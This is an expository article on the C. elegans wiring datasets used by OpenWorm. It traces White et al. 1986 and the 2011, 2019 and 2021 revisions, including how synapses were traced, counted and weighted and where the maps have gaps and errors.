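# The C. elegans wiring datasets used by OpenWorm, from White et al. 1986 to Witvliet et al. 2021

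## How was the first wiring diagram of the worm made, and what does it contain?

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about 1 mm long that lives in damp soil and rotting vegetation and eats bacteria. Its two sexes are males and hermaphrodites. A hermaphrodite is in effect a female that also makes some sperm and can fertilise its own eggs. The hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. *Nervous System*, in the online anatomy atlas WormAtlas, divides them into 20 in the pharynx, the muscular pump that takes in and grinds food, and 282 in the rest of the body. Males have 383 neurons, according to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015).

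The worm was the first animal for which biologists made a connectome, a map of the synapses in a nervous system that shows which cells they join and how strongly. Synapses are either chemical or electrical. At a chemical synapse, one cell releases a transmitter onto another, so the connection runs one way. An electrical synapse, or gap junction, is a channel that couples two cells electrically and has no visible direction. A chemical synapse from a neuron onto a muscle cell is called a neuromuscular junction.

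OpenWorm is an open science project that builds software for simulating the worm, beginning with its nervous system. The project's 2014 paper, *OpenWorm*, describes the aim as a general framework from which researchers can make a family of models. To build these models, researchers need to know which cells contact each other, and the project relies on published wiring maps for this information.

White, Southgate and colleagues published the first wiring diagram of the worm in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1986). They worked at the Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, where Sydney Brenner had chosen the worm in the 1960s because it was small enough for its wiring to be described completely. He wanted to learn how genes specify a nervous system and how a nervous system produces behaviour.

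### From thin sections to a composite diagram

Synapses are too small for a light microscope, so the Cambridge group used serial-section electron microscopy, which involves cutting an animal into thousands of very thin slices, imaging them in order and tracing cells from slice to slice. Nichol Thomson, an experienced electron microscopist, cut the slices. Emmons recounts that Thomson's first attempt at *C. elegans* gave a poor result because the specimen was a dauer larva, a survival form with an impenetrable cuticle. Brenner asked him to try again, and an adult gave a clear image.

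The group fixed each worm in osmium tetroxide, cut it in half, embedded the halves in resin and sliced them crosswise with a diamond knife. They left out glutaraldehyde, the usual first fixative, which would have preserved fine structure better. Osmium alone made cell membranes stand out, and tracers follow membranes. The sections were about 50 nm thick, so a whole worm would yield some 20,000 of them. The group photographed every section of the nerve ring, the dense bundle of nerve fibres around the throat that forms the main part of the worm's brain, and pieced each image together from four prints. Where fibres only ran along in a bundle, every third section was usually enough. Most of the reconstruction came from about 8,000 prints.

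Brenner wanted a computer to do the tracing. In 1969 he hired John White, a physics graduate who knew computer graphics, and the laboratory bought a Modular I, a room-sized machine that took its input from punched paper tape. It had so little software that the group had to write an operating system, a text editor and a disk filing system before anyone could start tracing neurons. They also built a device that aligned the micrographs and copied them onto a filmstrip. A projector displayed the images one at a time on a digitising tablet, where an operator traced the cell outlines. The system eventually ran, and White described it in his doctoral thesis, but with 64 K of memory it never worked well enough to trace a whole nervous system.

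So the group went back to working on paper. Eileen Southgate, a technician, printed the micrographs on glossy sheets of 12 by 16 inches. Brenner had earlier marked transparent overlays with wax pencils and felt tips, but these were too thick for the smallest fibres and came in too few colours. Rotring Rapidograph drafting pens were finer and came in more colours, and their ink could be removed with alcohol. Southgate wrote a coloured number on each fibre directly on the print and used the same number for that fibre throughout the stack. When two numbered tracks met at a branch point, they belonged to the same neuron, so she erased one set of numbers and replaced it with the other.

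After the labelling, the tracers recorded the synapses by following each fibre through every section in which it appeared and listing all its contacts. Each contact was between two cells, so it should have appeared on two lists. The group rechecked any that appeared on only one.

A series, or EM series, is the set of slices and images from one worm, known by a label such as N2U. None of Thomson's series covered an entire animal, so White and colleagues combined several.

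| Series | Animal | Main coverage | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2T | adult hermaphrodite | head, in front of the nerve ring | part of the composite |
| N2U | adult hermaphrodite | nerve ring and more than half the body | main source for head and front half |
| N2Y | adult male | body between N2U and JSE | bridge across the gap |
| JSE | adult hermaphrodite | tail and part of the rear nerve cords | part of the composite |
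| JSH | larva in the fourth and last stage | nerve ring and front of the ventral nerve cord | check on N2U |

Where two series overlapped, the tracers could recognise the same neuron in both animals by the position of its cell body, its fibre's place in the bundle and its typical synapses. This let them keep track of a neuron from one worm to the next and draw one composite diagram. Mulcahy, Witvliet and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* that the composite is valid only to the extent that different worms have the same wiring, which a handful of partial specimens could make plausible but not measure.

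Emmons counts 15 years from White's arrival in 1969 to the finished diagram, while OpenWorm's history page gives 13. Work on the computer took several of those years. The tracing was also slow, and Xu, Jarrell and colleagues (2013), in *Computer Assisted Assembly of Connectomes from Electron Micrographs*, estimate that the whole effort took more than 12 person-years. They later re-traced the N2U series in several months with their own software. White and colleagues say their biggest problem was finding errors. White (2000), in *Worm tales*, recalls that the group could take its time because it did not have to publish every year to survive. He gives much of the credit to technical staff like Southgate, who worked steadily while the scientists worked in bursts that did not last.

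The manuscript reached the Royal Society in August 1984 as two copies, each filling six loose-leaf notebooks labelled "The mind of a worm". Brenner's covering letter explained that the proper title was inside. The paper was 450 pages long, 350 over the journal's limit, and would cost more than £17,000 to print, so it had to wait for funds and was not published until November 1986. The editors used the label as the running head at the top of the pages, which amused the authors, and the nickname stuck.

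### What the paper contains

White and colleagues sort the 302 neurons into 118 classes of one to thirteen cells each. Cells in the same class have similar shapes and connect to similar partners, differing only in position. The paper describes 104 of the classes in detail. The other 14 belong to the pharynx, which Donna Albertson and Thomson had mapped in a 1976 paper. Only one pair of neurons, called RIP, links the pharynx's nervous system to the rest.

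Most of the paper is an appendix that covers the neuron classes in alphabetical order. Each entry has a drawing of the cells' fibres, with the nerve ring flattened like a map projection and every synapse marked along the fibre. An arrow stands for a chemical synapse and points from sender to receiver, and a T stands for a gap junction. Electron micrographs of representative synapses and lists of partners accompany the drawings. Separate circuit diagrams summarise the links between whole classes, leaving out links that White et al. judged insignificant.

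Altogether the authors report about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 neuromuscular junctions and 600 gap junctions.

White et al. 1986 presents the wiring in drawings meant for looking up individual neurons. A simulation needs an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column per cell that gives the strength of each connection, and this had to be extracted from the drawings. Richard Durbin, then in the same group, typed up the nerve ring data from N2U and JSH as a text file. In his notes, which WormAtlas' *Neuronal Wiring* reproduces, he mentions that the typing revealed various inconsistencies, so the file differs from the printed paper in places.

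### Counting synapses and counting connections

The round totals are hard to use. In an electron micrograph of the worm, the sending side of a chemical synapse has a dark patch on its membrane and a cluster of transmitter-filled vesicles, but the receiving side usually has no mark, so the tracer infers the receiver from its position. Often two or three cells lie against the same release site. This is called a polyadic synapse (dyadic with two receivers, triadic with three).

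A hypothetical neuron A has five release sites along its fibre. Four face only neuron B, and the fifth faces both B and another cell, C. Counting release sites gives five synapses, while counting each sender-receiver pairing at each site gives six. Listing every pairing under both the sender and the receiver gives twelve entries. If C is a muscle cell, the fifth site is also a neuromuscular junction, because White and colleagues use that term wherever at least one receiver is muscle. All of these counts are valid, but White and colleagues don't state which rule produced their total of 5,000. WormAtlas also notes that the 1986 tables do not consistently mark polyadic contacts (those with more than one receiver) as such.

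A connection is a pair of cells with at least one synapse between them, or an edge in a graph of the connectome. Neuron A has two connections, to B and to C, however one counts its synapses. The number of synapses is the connection's weight, here five for B and one for C. In the real worm, the largest number of synapses White and colleagues saw between two fibres was nineteen, from the neuron AVDL onto AVAR, and these count as one connection. Around five was more typical, and many pairs had only one. A total of synapses therefore cannot be compared with a total of connections, and a new map may raise one figure while barely changing the other.

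At a polyadic synapse, several cells face one release site, and White and colleagues could not tell whether all of them had receptors for the transmitter. They were inclined to think most did, because the same combinations of cells kept recurring. The neurons AIA and AIB, for example, often sit side by side opposite one release site. This recurrence is decent evidence only for the common combinations.

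### What is missing

The largest gap is in the ventral nerve cord, the tract along the belly that holds most of the motor neurons for crawling. The group had no hermaphrodite data between the rear end of N2U and the front end of JSE, so they used the male instead. They justified this by arguing that the male's motor neurons in that stretch had essentially the same synapses as their counterparts further forward in the hermaphrodite. But extra fibres from male-specific neurons in the tail run through the same cord, which made fibres with few distinguishing features hard to identify. The neuron PVT sends a thick fibre forward from the tail, and this fibre was still present at the front end of JSE. The group could not tell whether it stops soon after or continues as two fibres they had attributed to another neuron.

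According to WormAtlas, the early maps lacked connection details for 58 motor neurons in the ventral cord. Some of these details were left out of the published paper, because the 1986 paper plots only one typical member of each motor neuron class and any atypical ones. Later compilers, who could draw on the original group's handwritten notes, filled most of the gap. Other regions had no usable images. The dorsal side around the middle of the body was not documented, and nobody examined the sublateral cords, four thin bundles that run beneath the muscles, at high magnification.

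The paper details which motor neurons reach the first 32 of the worm's 95 body-wall muscle cells, which are in the head and neck. WormAtlas reports that there is no direct mapping from neuron to muscle cell for the other 63, so anyone who needs one has to guess from which muscles lie alongside a neuron's junctions.

The paper also has no measurements of synapse size for calculating weights. White and colleagues saw that sizes varied greatly, and in the circuit diagrams they graded the prominence of chemical connections from 1 to 4, based on both the number and size of the synapses. These grades are judgements about whole classes of cells, so they don't give modellers a figure for how strongly one neuron affects another.

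Some signals leave no trace in micrographs. White et al. (1986) acknowledged that peptides and other transmitters can diffuse between cells that no synapse connects, which is now called extrasynaptic signalling. They gave egg-laying as a likely example. Laser experiments had shown that worms need the HSN neurons to lay eggs, yet the map shows almost no synapses onto HSN. They suggested that HSN either senses something itself or receives signals by diffusion.

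### The errors the authors named

White and colleagues rank three sources of error by how often they occurred. The most common was human error, when a tracer following a long, featureless bundle accidentally swapped two labels. The second was blurring in the nerve ring, where many fibres run nearly parallel to the cut, so the knife slices their membranes at an angle. White and colleagues were surprised that dirt on the sections, and sections hidden behind the bars of the supporting grid, caused the fewest mistakes. OpenWorm's page on the dataset, *White et al. 1986*, lists the same three sources.

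The group found errors mainly by looking for improbable results, such as a fibre attached to two cell bodies or to none. Most of the nervous system is the same on the left and right, so they also treated any asymmetry as suspect and went back to the prints. This was sensible, but mistakes that happened to preserve the symmetry were probably not rechecked. Independent reconstructions gave some protection against errors: JSH for the nerve ring, another series for the ventral cord, and a separate study of the tail by David Hall that reached essentially the same structure. The journal's review gave no further protection, because Brian Boycott, who was both editor and reviewer, left the maps alone on the ground that "after all, few will read the detail".

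All three named errors concern following a fibre. Deciding what counts as a synapse, and which cells receive it, is a separate difficulty. Xu and colleagues later measured it by comparing how two people independently scored the same 119 chemical synapses in micrographs of a male's tail. The two agreed completely on 41%. They differed only over size for another 25% and disagreed about a receiving cell for 20%, and the remaining 14% were synapses that only one of them had marked. The 1986 map ignores size, and by that standard they agreed on about two thirds of the synapses. This figure does not transfer directly to the hermaphrodite, because the male's tail is unusually intricate, with branching neurons that kept the Cambridge group from finishing their own map of it in the 1970s. The disagreements still suggest caution about any connection that rests on a single small synapse, and White and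 colleagues themselves thought that such synapses were probably not very significant.

### The touch circuit

The diagram pointed to an obvious circuit for light touch, though Emmons writes that it did not for many other behaviours. A worm stroked gently near the head backs away, and one stroked near the tail moves forward. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston suspected that a few neurons sensed this touch. These neurons run just under the cuticle and contain unusually large microtubules, the protein tubes that stiffen a cell. When Chalfie and Sulston killed them with a laser beam focused through the microscope, the worms no longer responded to the stroke of an eyebrow hair.

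The diagram showed that the touch neurons of the front half, ALM and AVM, and those of the rear, PLM, connect to a small set of interneurons whose fibres run along the ventral cord. Two classes of these interneurons, AVB and PVC, contact the motor neurons VB and DB. Three others, AVA, AVD and AVE, contact VA and DA. If the first set of connections drives forward crawling and the second drives backward crawling, the worm's direction depends on which interneurons the touch neurons connect to. Chalfie and colleagues, including White, also tested this with the laser. Young larvae needed their DB neurons to crawl forward and their DA neurons to crawl backward. The VA and VB neurons do not exist yet at that age, so their roles are inferred from the inputs they share with DA and DB respectively.

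The laser experiments showed no sign that another neuron, PVM, takes part in the response, although its internal structure is the same as that of the touch neuron AVM and suggests that it belongs to the circuit. In the diagram, PVM's synapses go mainly to PDE, another sensory neuron.

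## What did the revisions of 2011 and 2019 correct, add and estimate?

A connectivity table based on the 1986 paper alone would have had large gaps in the ventral cord. A compilation made before 2011 had filled these gaps by assuming that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of the rest. Varshney, Chen and colleagues considered this unjustified and went back to the Cambridge group's prints and notebooks for *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011).

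Their data were in use long before the paper came out. Beth Chen, David Hall and Dmitri Chklovskii first analysed them in 2006, in a paper on how far the need to keep wiring short explains where neurons are located. WormAtlas has a version of the table dated February 2006, and a preprint by Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2009) describes how the group assembled it.

### Filling in the ventral cord

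The group began by entering each neuron's partners and synapse types from the 1986 diagrams, tables and text into a database. They added Durbin's revised data from N2U for the front of the worm, and cross-checked the tail data against a separate reconstruction that Hall and Russell published in 1991.

The ventral cord was harder, because White and colleagues had recorded its connections by class. They might list PVC, for example, without specifying the left cell (PVCL) or the right one (PVCR). Varshney and colleagues used the notebooks and micrographs to identify the cell. When the printed total for a class differed from the sum of the left and right counts in the notebooks, they kept the printed total and split it in the notebooks' proportions. If the paper gave 12 synapses and the notebooks gave 6 on the left and 3 on the right, the table would show 8 and 4. Some weights in the table are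 therefore estimates rather than direct counts.

The published work combined still left 64 neurons with large gaps or no data, and 61 of these were motor neurons in the ventral cord. The notebooks, now in an archive at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, contained full reconstructions of 24 of the 64 and partial ones of another 38. They were hard to decipher because the colour code for a neuron changed with the animal, the nerve cord and the magnification. The group also checked every neuron in the ventral cord against the micrographs and made more than 600 updates, many of which added neuromuscular junctions that the original tracers had missed.

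Nobody had imaged the dorsal side between the vulva and the tail at high magnification, so the notebooks could not be used to fill that gap. The group took new micrographs of Thomson's surviving slices of N2U, but could use only one in every two or three because of their condition. The new images covered about 9 µm of a worm 1 mm long and added data for three motor neurons before resources ran out. WormAtlas lists 15 motor neurons that still have no dorsal reconstruction.

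Fluorescent proteins make single neurons visible under a light microscope. Using this method, Oliver Hobert and Hall noticed that the 1986 map had probably swapped the front fibres of two tail neurons, DVB and PVT. Varshney and colleagues therefore swapped the two neurons' connections in front of the vulva. In total, their revision added or changed more than 3,000 synaptic contacts.

### The self-consistency rule and the two matrices

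The compilers then tested the table with the same kind of cross-check the Cambridge tracers had used on their lists. If one record has neuron A sending a chemical synapse to neuron B, another must have B receiving one from A. Likewise, a gap junction listed between C and D must also be listed between D and C. The group went back to the micrographs and notebooks to resolve the mismatches, which involved 561 synapses on 108 neurons.

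This rule catches typing errors and contacts that a tracer noted from one side only. If a fibre is mislabelled, both records name the same wrong cell and the rule can't catch the error, so the swap of DVB and PVT could easily have passed.

Once the records matched, Varshney and colleagues could write the network as two adjacency matrices, one for chemical synapses and one for gap junctions. In each, the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the number of contacts from neuron *i* to neuron *j*. The chemical matrix is directed. If A makes five synapses onto B, then row A, column B contains 5, while row B, column A contains the number of synapses B makes onto A, which may be zero. The gap junction matrix is symmetric because gap junctions have no visible direction. Two gap junctions between A and B appear as a 2 in both entries, but the total is still two, not four.

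Every contact has the same weight regardless of its size. At a polyadic synapse, each receiving cell counts in full. The group also tried counting these contacts at half weight, which changes results that depend on weights but not which cells are connected. No entry is negative, since micrographs of the worm don't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target.

The final tally is 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 gap junctions and 1,410 neuromuscular junctions. The chemical synapses form 2,194 connections between neurons, averaging 2.9 synapses each, and the gap junctions form 514. White and colleagues had reported about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons. Some of the increase comes from the new data, but some could also come from a different way of counting polyadic synapses.

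These networks cover 279 of the 302 neurons. Varshney and colleagues updated only the nervous system outside the pharynx, which left out the 20 pharyngeal neurons. They also dropped CANL, CANR and VC06 because these make no synapses with other neurons. WormAtlas lists 280 neurons for the same data because it keeps VC06, which has one neuromuscular junction.

### What the 2011 data still lacked

Varshney and colleagues estimate that their diagram is about 90% complete. Antibody staining, which makes synapses visible under a light microscope, indicated that about 5% of the chemical synapses were missing, mostly from thinly sampled cords along the sides and back. Many gap junctions are probably also missing, because they are hard to recognise in conventionally prepared specimens. The data for the rear half of the midbody still come from the male N2Y, so the "hermaphrodite" table includes male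 data for a region with many motor neurons for crawling.

To see how much errors would matter, the group moved each gap junction to a random pair of neurons with a probability of 10%, and each chemical contact with a probability of 5%, then recalculated the network's properties. They repeated this 1,000 times. Broad measures, such as the average number of steps between two neurons, were reasonably stable. Predictions of how activity spreads through the network, which a simulation depends on, were more sensitive. The group tested these predictions with only a tenth as many random errors, and calculated that in the worst case even small errors could scramble most of the predicted activity patterns.

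Muscles do not appear in the two matrices. The main table lists only reconstructed neuromuscular junctions, and a separate file assigns them to particular muscles for the 2006 model of neuron positions. For the 63 body-wall muscles that the 1986 paper had not covered, the compilers assumed that a motor neuron contacts every muscle alongside its junctions. They divided the junctions equally among those muscles, so twelve junctions beside three muscles would give four each. They gave neurons with incomplete reconstructions the average for their class. The last three muscles in the tail had no junctions alongside them, so the compilers connected them to the rearmost motor neurons.

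### A new annotation, and a second sex

Cook, Jarrell and colleagues (2019), in *Whole-animal connectomes of both Caenorhabditis elegans sexes*, re-annotated the old prints and added the first map of a male's head, from a new series called N930. Jarrell and colleagues had already mapped the male's tail in 2012 from 1970s micrographs. With maps of both the male's head and tail, the group could assemble a connectome for each sex that runs from sensory neurons to muscles and other organs.

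| | Hermaphrodite | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | 385 |
| Muscles | 132 | 155 |
| Other target organs and cells | 26 | 39 |
| Total nodes | 460 | 579 |
| Chemical edges | 4,887 | 5,315 |
| Gap junction edges | 1,447 | 1,755 |

The 2019 revision lists two more neurons in the male than Emmons counted in 2015. Its edge counts are not directly comparable with the 2,194 chemical connections of 2011, because the 2019 graphs include the pharynx, the muscles and other organs.

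OpenWorm's *Cook et al. 2019* lists the main corrections. PVT extends all the way to the head and DVB ends in the middle of the body, which answers the question White and colleagues had left open about PVT. The 1986 tracers had also switched PVCL and PVCR at section 1656 of N2U's ventral cord, an error that affects a simulation of individual cells but not a diagram of classes. RIM, RMF and RMG were reclassified from motor neurons to interneurons, and SAB, SIA and SIB from interneurons to motor neurons. Cook and colleagues could not find the neuromuscular junctions that the 1986 paper reported for RMF.

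They also scored contacts that earlier tracers had noted only occasionally, such as synapses onto the hypodermis, the layer of cells beneath the cuticle. In the head, they traced muscle arms, the thin extensions that muscle cells send to the nerves to receive input.

Cook and colleagues studied the pharynx separately in 2020. In OpenWorm's *Pharynx Cook2020 data*, the 20 pharyngeal neurons have 148 chemical connections among themselves. All 20 receive input from others in the group, and all except MCL and MCR send output.

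### Weights by section count

Cook and colleagues measured a synapse's size by the number of consecutive sections in which it appears. A connection's weight is the sum of its synapses' sizes. In the hermaphrodite, ADL, a neuron in the head that senses chemicals, makes 13 synapses onto AVA, one of the interneurons for backward crawling. These synapses span 22 sections in total, so the connection has a weight of 22. Under the 2011 rule, it would have a weight of 13. In the male, Cook and colleagues found no synapses from ADL to AVA.

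The new weight is probably a better guide to strength than a simple count because it takes size into account. But a weight of 22 could also come from one very large synapse. Researchers who need to tell these cases apart can use a second set of matrices with plain synapse counts, which the online network catalogue entry *celegans_2019* also provides. The weight also depends on the angle of the cut. A synapse that stretches along its fibre crosses many sections if the fibre runs straight through them, as in the ventral cord, but fewer if the fibre runs nearly parallel to the cut, as many do in the nerve ring. Synapses with equal section counts in the two places may therefore differ in size.

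### Connections that nobody observed

The old prints had no usable images of some regions. Cook and colleagues filled these gaps with data from the opposite sex where it existed. Where neither sex had data, they inferred connections from those of neighbouring cells of the same kind. For example, a motor neuron with no images of its dorsal fibre would get the same pattern of muscle contacts as the next neuron of its class, shifted along the body.

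Outside the pharynx, extrapolation supplied 3.6% of the chemical edges between neurons, 13% of the gap junction edges and 45% of the edges from neurons to muscles.

There is evidence that motor neurons repeat in this way. Haspel and O'Donovan, whose 2011 and 2012 models WormAtlas hosts, found that the connections of motor neurons in the front half of the worm repeat more regularly than chance would produce. They extended the pattern towards the tail to build a model of six repeating segments. They later reduced the DA motor neurons in each segment from two to one, partly because the last two of the nine DA cells have a different shape from the others. So extrapolation is probably safer in the middle of the body than near the tail.

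The muscle edges matter most for models of crawling, in which a wave of bends travels along the body as muscles contract in turn. If the wave passes smoothly into the rear half in a simulation that uses the 2019 data, some of that smoothness may come from the regular pattern that Cook and colleagues entered. A model of how the head processes smells depends much less on extrapolated edges.

The data are also weak for the motor neurons whose fibres run in the sublateral cords. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, calculates from the 2019 weights that these neurons provide 41% of all synaptic input to the body-wall muscles, slightly more than the 37% from the ventral cord motor neurons. The 1986 map had no neuromuscular junctions for them along the body. According to OpenWorm's page, researchers first saw these synapses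 with fluorescent antibodies and then confirmed them by sampling several animals, without reconstructing the cords. The 41% is therefore much less certain than a figure from continuous tracing would be.

Emmons noticed that the 2019 data contain disproportionately many gap junctions towards the rear of the worm, so the annotators may have missed some in front or marked too many behind. He thinks most of the scored junctions are real. Thomson prepared the front and rear series in the same period, and the images look alike. The junctions also recur where one would expect. For example, the neuron PVP has strong gap junctions with AQR in the head and with AQR's counterpart PQR in the tail, in both sexes. If there is an error, Emmons expects it to be an undercount in N2U, the front series, which would mean the worm has more electrical coupling than the map shows. His argument supports strong,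 repeated connections like these better than a junction that appears once in a single section.

### How different are the sexes?

The two sexes share 294 neurons. The hermaphrodite has another 8, and the male has another 91, many of them for mating. Cook and colleagues estimate that 10 to 30% of the substantial connections among shared neurons also differ in strength between the sexes.

Some of the differences are large. Emmons points to gap junctions between PVQ and the sensory neuron PHA, which span 70 sections in the male's tail and are absent in the hermaphrodite. He is less sure of others, such as a gap junction between PVR and ALNR that is present in the hermaphrodite but missing in the male, and he wants this difference confirmed before anyone relies on it.

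Differences between the male and hermaphrodite heads are hard to attribute to sex, because the data for the male's head come from one animal and worms of the same sex also differ. Durbin had warned users of his N2U and JSH files not to attribute differences between the two worms to sex or age, because chance could produce just as many and even the left and right sides of one worm differ noticeably. He thought at the time that JSH was a male, but WormAtlas's editors now believe it was a hermaphrodite, like N2U.

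Cook and colleagues checked some of the differences between the sexes with fluorescent labels that mark synapses between chosen neurons. This method lets researchers examine many worms, but only at the labelled pairs, so it cannot confirm the overall estimate of 10 to 30%. The group also filled gaps in one sex's map with data from the other, which hides any differences in those places.

### Errors in the 2019 data

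Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, compared their own maps of worm brains with the new annotation of N2U and found that eight pairs of neighbouring head muscles were misidentified in the annotation, four on each side of the body. The pairs were VL1 and VL2, VL5 and VL6, DL2 and DL3, DL5 and DL6, and their counterparts on the right. The team had traced the muscle arms in N2U themselves and confirmed in several other worms which arm belongs to which cell. They corrected the labels for their comparison.

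Relabelling could not fix every error. Nobody had traced the muscles DL7 and DL8 in the brain. The muscle VR2, which Cook and colleagues had labelled VR1, should have had more than 50 synapses, but the annotation included only one. These errors affect simulated head movements most, because the muscles are all in the head and neck.

Cook and colleagues have released newer versions of their data. WormWiring, which hosts the data, dates version 1.1 to 18 April 2020, and *celegans_2019* includes corrected matrices that the group released in July 2020. Both came out before Witvliet and colleagues published their list in August 2021, and neither WormWiring's release note nor the catalogue's description of the corrected files lists the changes. Emmons's 2024 analysis uses a hermaphrodite graph with 473 nodes, 13 more than in the 2019 paper, so the versions may also differ in size. Anyone simulating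 the head should therefore record which version they loaded and check the eight muscle pairs, DL7, DL8 and VR2 by hand.

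## How much does the wiring differ between worms and change as they grow?

The earlier maps rely on a single worm for most parts of the hermaphrodite's body. To see how the wiring changes with age and differs between worms, Witvliet and colleagues mapped the brains of eight hermaphrodites of different ages. The worms were genetically identical and grew up at the same temperature on the same food, so neither genes nor upbringing obviously explains differences in their wiring.

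### How the eight brains were mapped

Six of the worms were larvae, about 0, 5, 8, 16, 23 and 27 hours after hatching, and two were young adults at about 45 hours. The group estimated the larvae's ages mainly from cells that divide at known times. For example, the Q cells divide about three hours after hatching, and in the youngest larva they had not yet divided.

Witvliet and colleagues froze the worms under high pressure and cut them into sections 30 to 50 nm thick. They cut three worms by hand and the other five with a machine that collects the sections on tape. They reconstructed only the nerve ring and the ventral ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells next to it.

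Three people independently annotated the chemical synapses in each worm, and a synapse entered the final map only if at least two of them agreed. This is a useful safeguard, given how often Xu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about the male's tail. But all three counted any cell within 100 nm of a release site as a potential receiver, so agreement between them doesn't show whether that rule is too generous.

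The map also includes synapses of modulatory neurons, which release neuropeptides and monoamines. These synapses appear as swellings full of dark vesicles, and most have no marked release site. The annotators recorded neighbouring cells as their targets, although the transmitter may also diffuse further.

### Growth from hatching to adulthood

As the worm grows from about 250 to 1,150 µm long, the total length of the fibres in its brain also increases about fivefold. The fibres mostly keep their shapes and neighbours, but the number of chemical synapses rises from about 1,300 to 8,000.

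The newborn's synapses form about 800 connections, with an average of 1.7 synapses each. That makes about 1,360 synapses, so the total evidently counts every sender-receiver pair at a polyadic synapse. The 2011 table counts them the same way, but it has only 7,803 chemical synapses onto neurons and muscles for the whole body outside the pharynx, fewer than this count for the adult brain alone. The two projects probably used different criteria for identifying a synapse, so their totals can't reliably show how much wiring one worm has compared with another.

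Most of the new synapses strengthen existing connections. Connections present at birth grow from an average of 1.7 synapses to 6.9 in adults. Adults also have 2.4 times as many connections as newborn worms. New connections mostly form where two fibres already touch, and are more likely where the contact at birth was larger. Worms rarely lose connections as they grow.

Connections grow unevenly, so a modeller can't reproduce a larva's brain by scaling down an adult's weights. Neurons that have many connections at birth gain the most new inputs. A neuron's outputs strengthen at roughly the same rate, but its inputs don't, so some inputs come to dominate. The wiring also becomes more feedforward, with a larger share of synapses pointing from sensory neurons towards motor neurons. The number of modules, or groups of cells with similar connections, rises from two at birth to six in adults.

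### Stable, dynamic and variable connections

Witvliet and colleagues classified 3,113 different connections across the eight worms, and an average worm had 1,292 of them. They left out neurons born after hatching, since these cannot have connections at birth.

Witvliet et al. (2021) first labelled 1,647 connections as variable because they had no more than two synapses in two or more worms and differed between the left and right sides. They pooled the remaining 1,466 into 658 left-right pairs. They called a pair "developmentally dynamic" if its relative strength rose or fell consistently with age and its number of synapses changed at least fivefold. They chose the fivefold cutoff because the total number of synapses in the brain grows by roughly that much. They called any other pair stable if it appeared in at least seven worms, and variable if it appeared in fewer.

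| | Stable | Developmentally dynamic | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adult connections | about 43% | about 14% | about 43% |
| Share of synapses | about 72% | about 12% | about 16% |

In adults, about 43% of connections are variable, 43% are stable and 14% are dynamic. Variable connections have only a reported 16% of the synapses because most of them are weak, averaging 1.4 synapses compared with 6.6 for stable ones. A simulation that treats every connection as equally strong therefore gives variable connections far more influence than one that uses synapse counts.

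The group tried to filter out variable connections by ignoring weak ones, with cutoffs based on the number of synapses, their size and the number of receivers, but each cutoff that removed variable connections also removed stable ones. *A gene expression atlas of a juvenile nervous system* instead selects connections that recur across worms. For one comparison, it takes synapse counts from one of the young adults and keeps only connections that also appear in the other young adult and in both N2U and JSH. This is a reasonable way to find shared wiring, but the resulting network is sparser than that of any real worm.

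The amount of variation also depends on the type of neuron. Connections from modulatory neurons vary most, perhaps because their transmitters diffuse and don't need a precisely placed release site. Connections from motor neurons to muscles vary least, which helps in modeling head movement.

### Do the differences come from the worms or the annotators?

There is only one worm at each larval age, so the effects of age are hard to separate from individual differences. A connection found only in the 23-hour larva might be peculiar to that worm, or every worm might make it at that age and lose it later. The sorting rule would classify the connection as variable in either case, because it tests only for steady increases or decreases.

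To remove most of the effect of age, Witvliet and colleagues compared their two adults with the 1986 annotation of N2U. About 50% of the connections were still variable. However, Thomson prepared N2U in the 1970s with a different method, different people annotated it, and it was older than the new adults. *A multiscale brain map derived from whole-brain volumetric reconstructions* (Brittin, Cook and colleagues, 2021) estimates that N2U was three days into adulthood, while the new adults had only just matured.

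The connections recorded for a worm can depend heavily on the annotator. The 2019 re-annotation of the worm N2U added 1,109 connections to the 1986 version of the same brain region. Only 16% of them were among the connections shared by all three adults. Witvliet's group concluded that the 2019 annotators had used different criteria.

*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) provides similar evidence from fruit flies, comparing maps of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. On all four measures, changing only the synapse-detection software for one fly produced a difference more than half as large as the smallest difference between two flies. Attributing a difference between two maps to the animals themselves is therefore risky without a second reconstruction of the same animal.

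This problem affects the eight new brains less because one team annotated them all by the same rules. The team also looked for signs that the variable connections were mistakes. If annotators had recorded false connections at a fixed rate per synapse, neurons with more synapses should have had a larger proportion of variable connections, but they did not. Synapses in variable connections were also only slightly smaller than those in other connections.

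A third check is less convincing. The team found that 78% of the synapses in variable connections shared a release site with a synapse from a stable connection, and argued that they were therefore not annotation errors. This is good evidence that the release sites are real, but a bystander cell with no receptors for the transmitter would also pass this check. On average, receiving cells in variable connections also took up less of the area facing the release site, as expected if some were bystanders. So worms probably differ in which cells lie next to release sites, but fewer than half of the connections may differ in a way that affects signalling.

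### A reproducible core

Brittin and colleagues started from physical contacts instead, tracing the outline of every fibre in the nerve rings of N2U and JSH. They treated the left and right sides of each worm as separate samples, which gave them four samples. They discarded the smallest 35% of contacts, which made up 2% of the total contact area. About 40% of the contacts appeared on all four sides.

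They explained this with a model in which a fraction *f* of possible contacts are targets, each of which forms on a given side with probability *p*. The others form by chance with a lower probability *b*. The probability that a contact appears on exactly *k* of the four sides is then:

P(k) = C(4,k) × [f × p^k × (1 − p)^(4−k) + (1 − f) × b^k × (1 − b)^(4−k)]

Here C(4,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* sides out of four. The best fit had *f* = 0.44, *p* = 0.95 and *b* between roughly 0.25 and 0.30. With these values, targets seen on all four sides make up 36% of possible contacts (0.44 × 0.95^4), while chance contacts seen on all four sides make up less than 0.5%. A contact seen on all four sides is therefore almost certainly a target, but one seen on three sides has only a 68% chance of being one.

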